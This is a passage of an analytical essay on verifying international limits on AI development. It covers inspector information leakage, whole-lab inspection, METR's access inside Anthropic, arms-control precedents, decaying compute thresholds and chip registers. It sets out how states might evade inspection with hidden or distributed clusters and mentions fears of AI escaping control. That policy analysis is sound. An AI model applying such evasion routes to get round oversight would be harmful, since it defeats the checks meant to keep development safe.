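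In computer simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. But in a follow-up paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser and his colleagues acknowledged that no one had yet demonstrated a practical system. The method also needs a reference warhead, and the host has to convince the inspector that this warhead is real.

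### What inspectors of AI might learn

A warhead inspector can check that two objects match without examining how the bomb works, but in AI the process under inspection is often the secret. To confirm that a developer kept to its declaration, inspectors may need to know how it arranged its chips, what data it used and in what order, which competitors would pay well to learn. According to Daley, a monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

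Even a narrow report can reveal a lot when combined with other information. Suppose a company with 50,000 registered chips tells inspectors once a day whether its declared run is still going. After 70 days the answer changes to no. A rival who knows the register can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run to estimate that it used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reporting once a quarter would make the estimate less precise but also delay any warning.

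Engineers have built something like an information barrier for testing AI models. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini model without seeing its weights, using questions that Google could not see. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, then gave Google a confidential report. The process still required trusting Google at some points. The pilot tested how a finished model behaves, which is easier to check without revealing trade secrets than how a developer trained it.

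### Daley's feedback loop

Daley adds that efforts to solve the secrecy problem can make it worse. A government that fears spying limits the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival can recover some certainty by analyzing the data better, including with AI, but this also reveals more secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which require more access and revive the fear of spying.

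The inspected country also has to consider what a rival could later infer from stored records using better AI systems. A stronger monitoring tool can therefore reduce the range of agreements both sides would accept.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from the inspectors to ignore other information isn't enough. Engineers would have to test how much other information inspectors could infer by asking many questions and combining the answers with other sources.

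Daley acknowledges that little of this exists. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he says it is conjecture whether filterability could hold up against a hostile state. Filterability also can't limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere, and he expects it to slow the loop but not break it.

### Accepting the leak

A simpler response is to stop keeping secrets from inspectors. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and use AI agents to search the files. Companies already keep most of these records, so the system would need little new technology.

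This would let inspectors check much more than a compute threshold. They could look at the jobs using the most chips to see whether an AI system was designing its own successor, or examine training data to see which skills a company was trying to improve. But they could inspect only the companies they knew about, and finding hidden projects would depend on chip records, which Choussat and Khoja expect to be much more complete than smuggling cases suggest.

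They accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that this would change little because states can already steal them. Researchers move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, foreign agencies can bribe or coerce insiders, and software has exploitable flaws. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They count at least two frontier companies that have lost research secrets to theft, and think there are probably many more cases that are not public.

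But an inspector could learn more than a spy. A spy may obtain last month's code but miss the experiments that explain it, while an inspector could read everything as it was written and ask the engineers what it meant. Companies also behave as though their secrets still protect them. When outside assessors reported on Anthropic in November 2026, the company removed most of their best evidence because it might help other developers. This example is weaker than it looks, because publishing the material online would have given it to every competitor, and China may already have had some of it.

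Whole-lab inspection would also hurt the leader more than the follower. While the agreement held, limits on the follower's own training would stop it from using some of what it learned, but it could use all of it if the agreement collapsed. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is based on this danger, which the claim about theft doesn't remove.

Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors counted objects under covers, so their example is better evidence for shielding secrets than for revealing them.

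### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies began giving outside organisations access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. The team's six members use company equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with its own scope.

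The arrangement built on a pilot early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

An assessor working inside a company can disagree with it in public on an important point, as the first results from inside Anthropic show. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

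Readers could not check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so seeing it had not settled the question even for METR.

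Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would not be a meaningful check because it has close social ties to AI companies, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The published disagreement answers part of this criticism, but METR still depends on Anthropic's permission.

An international agreement would differ mainly in who the inspector is. Anthropic lets a friendly American organisation see its secrets and then controls what the organisation publishes. A Chinese inspector could report to Beijing without publishing anything, so secrets would have to be filtered out before the inspector saw the material. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could help if it reported only whether a state was complying, and METR's role is a little like that. But both governments would have to trust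 the third party to report violations and keep spies out, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq is a reason for doubt.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. The upper two are meant to address deliberate deception by the company, and the highest would give "treaty-grade" confirmation of the risks the company poses. It would require several independently chosen teams, unannounced visits, tamper-evident records and destructive testing of sample chips. METR's work at Anthropic falls well short of this level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the level might be feasible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

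### Three inspections or seven

Some doubt will remain however good the access is, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because an underground explosion could sometimes look like an earthquake on a seismograph.

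Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and five were nuclear tests. Three random inspections would have about a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have about a 92 per cent chance. The benefit of the four extra inspections can be calculated, but whether 60 per cent is enough is a matter of judgement. Daley stresses that neither government's number came from a technical expert. Other disputes also remained, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

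A related argument was about whether a state could hide a nuclear test by muffling the explosion. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground less, which makes the test harder to detect. But nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavity in secret and contain the blast. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that neither side's standard followed from the science.

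The same could happen with training spread over many small data centres. An opponent of an AI agreement could assume that spreading out the training loses no efficiency, that every site escapes notice and that no employee talks. Each assumption might be true, but all three are much less likely to be true at once.

Panda and McKeon warn against judging verification by the worst case, but acknowledge that governments find worst cases harder to set aside as the stakes rise. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the dominant fears are that a superintelligence will escape control or that a rival will cross an important threshold first.

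Their advice is easier to follow when an agreement leaves room for error. American officials could accept some doubt about whether Russia had slightly exceeded 1,550 warheads, because a few more would have changed little. If one hidden training run could decide the contest, governments could reasonably worry about even a small chance of missing it. They could reduce that worry by setting the threshold well below the level they fear, though a lower threshold is harder to enforce.

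Daley proposes testing the doubts before negotiators take fixed positions. Independent teams would try agreed methods of evasion and publish how often they succeeded, with error margins, while a panel with security clearance handled the dangerous details. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before governments used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

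### What states have accepted

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have collected the terms of arms control agreements, which teams analysed at a two-day event in April 2026. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification provisions are. The score combines six features and gives the most weight to the number of checking methods and the depth of access.

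| Agreement | Score | Who checks whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| START I | 58.7 | The United States and Russia, each other |
| New START | 56.8 | The United States and Russia, each other |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | The United States and Russia, each other |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 | The IAEA, Iran |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 | Members fly over each other's territory |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | No inspectorate |
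| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | Members observe each other's activities |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows that danger alone does not produce inspections. Wan and colleagues think the strongest systems came from political symmetry, in which both sides had equal reason and ability to demand checks. That fits the treaties between the superpowers but not the case of Iran, which accepted some of the most intensive checks on the list in exchange for relief from economic sanctions, without inspecting anyone in return.

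*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers a broader set of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The essay defines verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but its examples include the INF Treaty and START, under which the two sides checked each other, so the category is broader than its definition.

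For AI, Wan, Miars and colleagues expect reporting duties and automatic triggers for inspection to be easier to agree on than the deep access to systems or training data that whole-lab inspection would require.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who carries out inspections under 33 treaties. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In larger agreements, international institutions did nearly half of the inspecting. Daley's jointly run secretariat would therefore be unusual for a deal between two rivals. It would also struggle to recruit senior AI engineers, who may earn $500,000 or more a year, while international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000.

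All these figures cover signed agreements. They leave out failed negotiations, where the conflict between transparency and security is likely to have done the most damage.

### Rivals who expect a decisive lead

American and Soviet leaders came to accept that neither could escape retaliation, so a few hundred extra warheads were worth little. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint. He thinks mutual warning is attractive if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to reveal its work, although the country behind might welcome an agreement.

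In Coe and Vaynman's model, a decisive lead is a very large prize for cheating. A deal is still possible, but it needs closer and more frequent checks, which are likely to expose more secrets. The side that gives up its chance of winning also needs a reward, as Iran did. The model assumes that both sides know how valuable the prize is and how likely a secret effort is to succeed. Neither government knows this about advanced AI, and their estimates could change with each new AI system.

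States may not need equal strength to agree on limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and their own advantage, often in the same negotiation, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A leader might accept limits that preserved its lead and a follower might accept limits that gave it time, but they would still have to find terms that suited both. An analysis in War on the Rocks notes that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and questions the assumption that arms control must preserve parity.

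Sceptics think this asks too much of hostile governments. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that opponents will not limit weapons they consider critical to their aims, and that the US government tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations alive. If that is right, better evidence of cheating would not help much, because the US government would probably not act on it.

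Whether a lead in AI would last depends partly on how much AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If they speed it up a lot, the leading country could pull further ahead every month. Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence when METR was trying to measure this effect at the company. Governments would need such evidence to judge whether they had a common interest in limits, but the companies that hold it have commercial reasons to keep it private.

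## How quickly a limit on AI goes out of date

The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, is 8 kg, and critics would lower it to about 1 kg. After eighty years of weapons design, those two figures differ by only a factor of eight. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by that much in one or two years, so a compute threshold that catches every dangerous training run when governments sign an agreement could soon miss many of them.

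If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need this many after t years:

C ÷ aᵗ

A common estimate of *a* is 3. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes a ninth as much in two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The number of H100s needed to finish the job in 90 days falls from 32,000 to about 3,600, even without faster chips. Scher and Thiergart give a similar example, in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. A cluster of 3,600 H100s is also harder to find, since it draws about 5 MW, compared with 45 MW for 32,000.

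The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year over the long run and have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If a threshold were fixed at that level, inspectors would have more declared runs to check every year, while new runs as capable as today's largest would use less compute and fall below the threshold.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

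Researchers have two main ways to estimate *a*. One is to pick a level of performance, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute required falls. The other is to fit a statistical model that links compute, date and performance across many AI systems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) collects the results, including a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used both methods. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

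| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | What 32,000 chips become in two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 3,600 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 3,600 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 890 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 320 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 80 |

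The figure of 60 in MIRI's title is a weighted average over several levels of performance. The median was 16, and the overall guess, which allows for other considerations, was 20.

Epoch's range is wide enough to change what kind of agreement is possible. If the true rate is 2, the number of chips needed falls from 32,000 to 8,000 in two years, which is still enough to fill a large building, but if it is 50, the number falls to 13, which fit in two servers.

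The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because models reach top scores on most benchmarks too soon for anyone to measure a long trend. With so few data points, comparing one pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Statistical models may also rely on the assumption that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of one published estimate.

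A simpler comparison supports the lower estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Epoch estimates from this that training became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year. However, most estimates leave out much of the progress in later stages of training, such as learning by trial and error. The five studies also share much of their data, so they confirm each other less than independent results would. A treaty that assumed the compute needed falls threefold each year would be using one of the lower recent figures.

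Efficiency differs between companies as well as over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At that extreme, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one company could match a run of 10²⁶ by another. An inspector who measured the compute of both runs perfectly would still wrongly conclude that the larger run produced the more capable model. The study covers only models that do not reason at length before answering, so the spread among current models may differ.

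### Whether a cap on compute also slows the gains

If better methods depended on ever larger training runs, an agreement that capped compute would also make its own threshold go out of date more slowly. Daley's agreement would not have this effect, because it lets declared runs grow without limit.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small language models. Earlier work had estimated that better methods raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team swapped individual modern components for older ones and measured how much extra compute a model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with improvements reported elsewhere, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

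They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help large models more than small ones. The bigger change was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Transformers needed about 1/8 of the compute that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about 1/29 to reach a higher level. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

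This would help inspectors, because someone training on a small hidden cluster would gain much less from new methods than the leading companies do. A gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years is at most 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would still need about 14,000 after two years.

However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating to about 10²³. The thresholds under discussion range from 10²² to 10²⁶. The team also did not test the effect of better training data, which Epoch thinks may account for most of the progress. Epoch adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale would.

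Some of the better data comes from distillation, which needs a stronger model to supply the answers. A treaty that stopped frontier training would therefore gradually cut off this source of data, but developers could still use answers they had already collected.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it takes to invent a method. It lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the original papers' experiments. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on machines with eight chips each. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute. A cap of eight H100s per developer would still have allowed about half of the 36, and so would a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

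These figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests on large models. The compute used in such experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap near those levels might then slow research.

The two studies are compatible, because a method can take little compute to invent but produce gains only in large models. Under a cap, researchers could keep finding promising methods but couldn't check which ones worked at full scale. If the agreement collapsed, they would have several years of untested ideas to try at once.

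Governments could resolve much of this uncertainty fairly cheaply. A training run of 10²³ FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about three days, so a public laboratory could repeat the comparison between old and new methods at that scale and include both old and new training data. If the gains shrank sharply at lower compute, small hidden clusters would be less of a worry.

AI systems that do research could change how quickly a limit goes out of date. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models of AI research. In one, more research effort can easily make up for scarce compute, but it hardly can in the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still finds the evidence mixed. According to that paper, the productivity gains from newer AI systems are probably approaching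 the point at which AI research could keep accelerating itself.

### More capability without more training

The threshold also becomes less effective when people use more compute to run a finished model. The model can work on a problem for longer, check its own answers or make several attempts without adding to its training compute.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how performance on hacking tasks changed when models could use more tokens on each task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, they achieved the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. However, the benefit depends on the task. On a set of health questions, every model soon stopped improving as the number of tokens rose.

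Fifty million tokens is very little compute by the standards of a training threshold. For Kimi K3, the open model with 104 billion weights in use per token, it comes to:

2 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better methods also cut the price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year (range 1.5 to 6.8). At 3.2 a year, the same spending would buy about ten times as much use of models at that score after two years, even if hardware got no cheaper.

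*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but aren't enough on their own. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that if a dangerous use needs a lot of inference, only large clusters can support it, and inspectors would already be watching those. That may hold for some dangers, but AISI's results suggest that a single hacking attempt needs far less inference.

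Tests of capability go out of date too. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase each year. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend. AISI found that, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, they succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite, which take a person up to 12 hours. The suite could therefore no longer measure the limit of their abilities. Baker's example, a treaty that stops training at a set level of hacking skill, would need a steady supply of harder tests.

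### Inspections and treaties against training runs

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium metal within a month because a state needs 7 to 10 days to turn it into bomb components. The time needed to train an AI model of a given capability is much less stable. In the earlier example, 50,000 chips took about 70 days. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the same chips can train an equally capable model in 23 days after one year and 8 days after two. If it grows tenfold a year, they need 7 days after one year and 17 hours after two. No schedule of visits could keep up with that, which strengthens the case for instruments that report during a run.

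Governments also take years to repair a verification system. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors new powers. Uranium enrichment had changed little in that time, so those powers still suited the problem. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 729-fold in six years, and the task that needed 32,000 chips would need 44.

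The science behind the nuclear test ban took longer. In 1976 governments set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground explosions by sharing earthquake data. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Governments signed the treaty in 1996, and its monitoring system used many of the group's ideas. Daley notes that the group could rely on existing arms control institutions. He wants shorter rounds of testing for AI, which might start with unofficial exercises or parallel ones in each country.

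A treaty can allow faster changes to its technical rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for amending its lists of chemicals. But after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, new entries covering that family of agents took 27 months to come into force. At threefold growth a year, an AI threshold would have become nearly twelve times too high in that time.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

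Negotiators could avoid repeated votes by agreeing in advance that the threshold will fall. It would have to halve every seven and a half months to match a threefold yearly gain, or about every three and a half months to match a tenfold gain.

The rate is hard to choose. If the schedule assumes a factor of 3 per year and the true factor is 10, the threshold will be eleven times too high after two years. If the schedule assumes 10 and the true factor is 3, the threshold will be eleven times too low, and inspectors will spend much of their time on harmless runs. Governments that feared the first error more could start with a fast schedule and slow it down only when both sides agreed that tests supported this, so an objection from one side would leave the stricter rule in place.

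A lower threshold also forces inspectors to look for smaller clusters. At threefold growth a year, the cluster needed for the original capability shrinks from 32,000 H100s to 10,000 in about 13 months. A site with 10,000 H100s is roughly the smallest that outsiders can reliably find when nobody is hiding it. After about seven years, the cluster needed shrinks to 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored. At tenfold growth a year, it shrinks to 16 in a little over three years.

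Barnett (2026) argues that if the trend continues, a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, at which point limits based on compute would probably be infeasible. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A schedule can therefore keep a threshold useful for a few years, but not indefinitely while methods keep improving.

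### Limiting the research itself

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes general AI models more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. They worry about sudden advances as much as the steady trend. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip controls would not affect it.

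They would check the restriction partly through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower programmes. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes monitoring them more practical than monitoring the whole software industry. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

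The approved list is probably the strongest of these checks because it gives inspectors something concrete to examine. But it covers only the runs they can see, and a state could develop new methods and save them for a hidden cluster. The list would also have to cover training data. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, and much of that work looks like ordinary editing or programming, so investigators who focused on algorithm researchers could miss a large source of progress.

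Barnett expects some research limits to be necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he also lists ways those limits could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes, and a country without a secret programme would struggle to prove it. The small number of top researchers makes a secret programme harder to hide, because others might notice if they disappeared.

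That advantage would shrink if AI systems could do the research. Interviews with human staff would then reveal much less, and inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on, which is much harder than detecting a large training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) predicts that language models will keep improving even under the strictest hardware controls, and notes that few governments monitor algorithmic research, partly because they worry about harming innovation.

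### Waiting before using a new model

Slowing the use of AI in AI research is a narrower option. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for American legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

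Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reason the delays are short would apply under many other assumptions.

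In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a long enough slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

A waiting period in an agreement to limit AI would give inspectors 60 to 90 days to examine a declared model before it was used to build the next one. That is two or three times as long as the IAEA allows for detecting a plutonium diversion. But to enforce the wait, inspectors would have to confirm which models a company's researchers were using every day. It would also do nothing about undeclared models, since a government that had trained one in secret would have no reason to observe the waiting period.

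### Old chips lose value faster than old plutonium

Rapid progress also helps inspectors. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a store of it loses only about 0.14 per cent in fifty years. Since 1993, diplomats have discussed a treaty to stop countries producing fissile material for weapons. Such a treaty would leave existing stocks in place, and the plutonium in them would still be usable in bombs centuries later.

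Newer chips outclass old ones within a few years. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. If both rates continued and a register covered every new chip, the chips made before the register began would quickly become a small share of total capacity.

| Years after the register begins | Older chips' share of all computing | Older chips' share of capacity to run agents |
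| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 22% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.05% |

Registered chips would supply about 95 per cent of the capacity to run agents after two years, and about 95 per cent of all computing after three. Unlike with plutonium, controlling new production would then mean controlling nearly all the useful stock, even if the first inventory had been poor.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can monitor every factory. If Huawei's 3 per cent of shipments stayed outside the register, the unregistered share would never fall much below 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that production keeps growing. If an agreement slowed growth in capacity to 1.3-fold a year, registered chips would take more than eleven years to reach 95 per cent of the total.

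A falling share of unmonitored chips matters most to a government that fears losing a race, because a rival with a few old chips can't keep up with the newest data centres. When the danger is a particular capability, the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share, and better methods make each old chip more useful for a fixed task. Suppose a state hides 32,000 H100s and a tenth of them fail every year. After two years it has about 26,000 left. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that once needed all 32,000 now needs only about 3,600, so the state can train seven models in the time it once needed for one.
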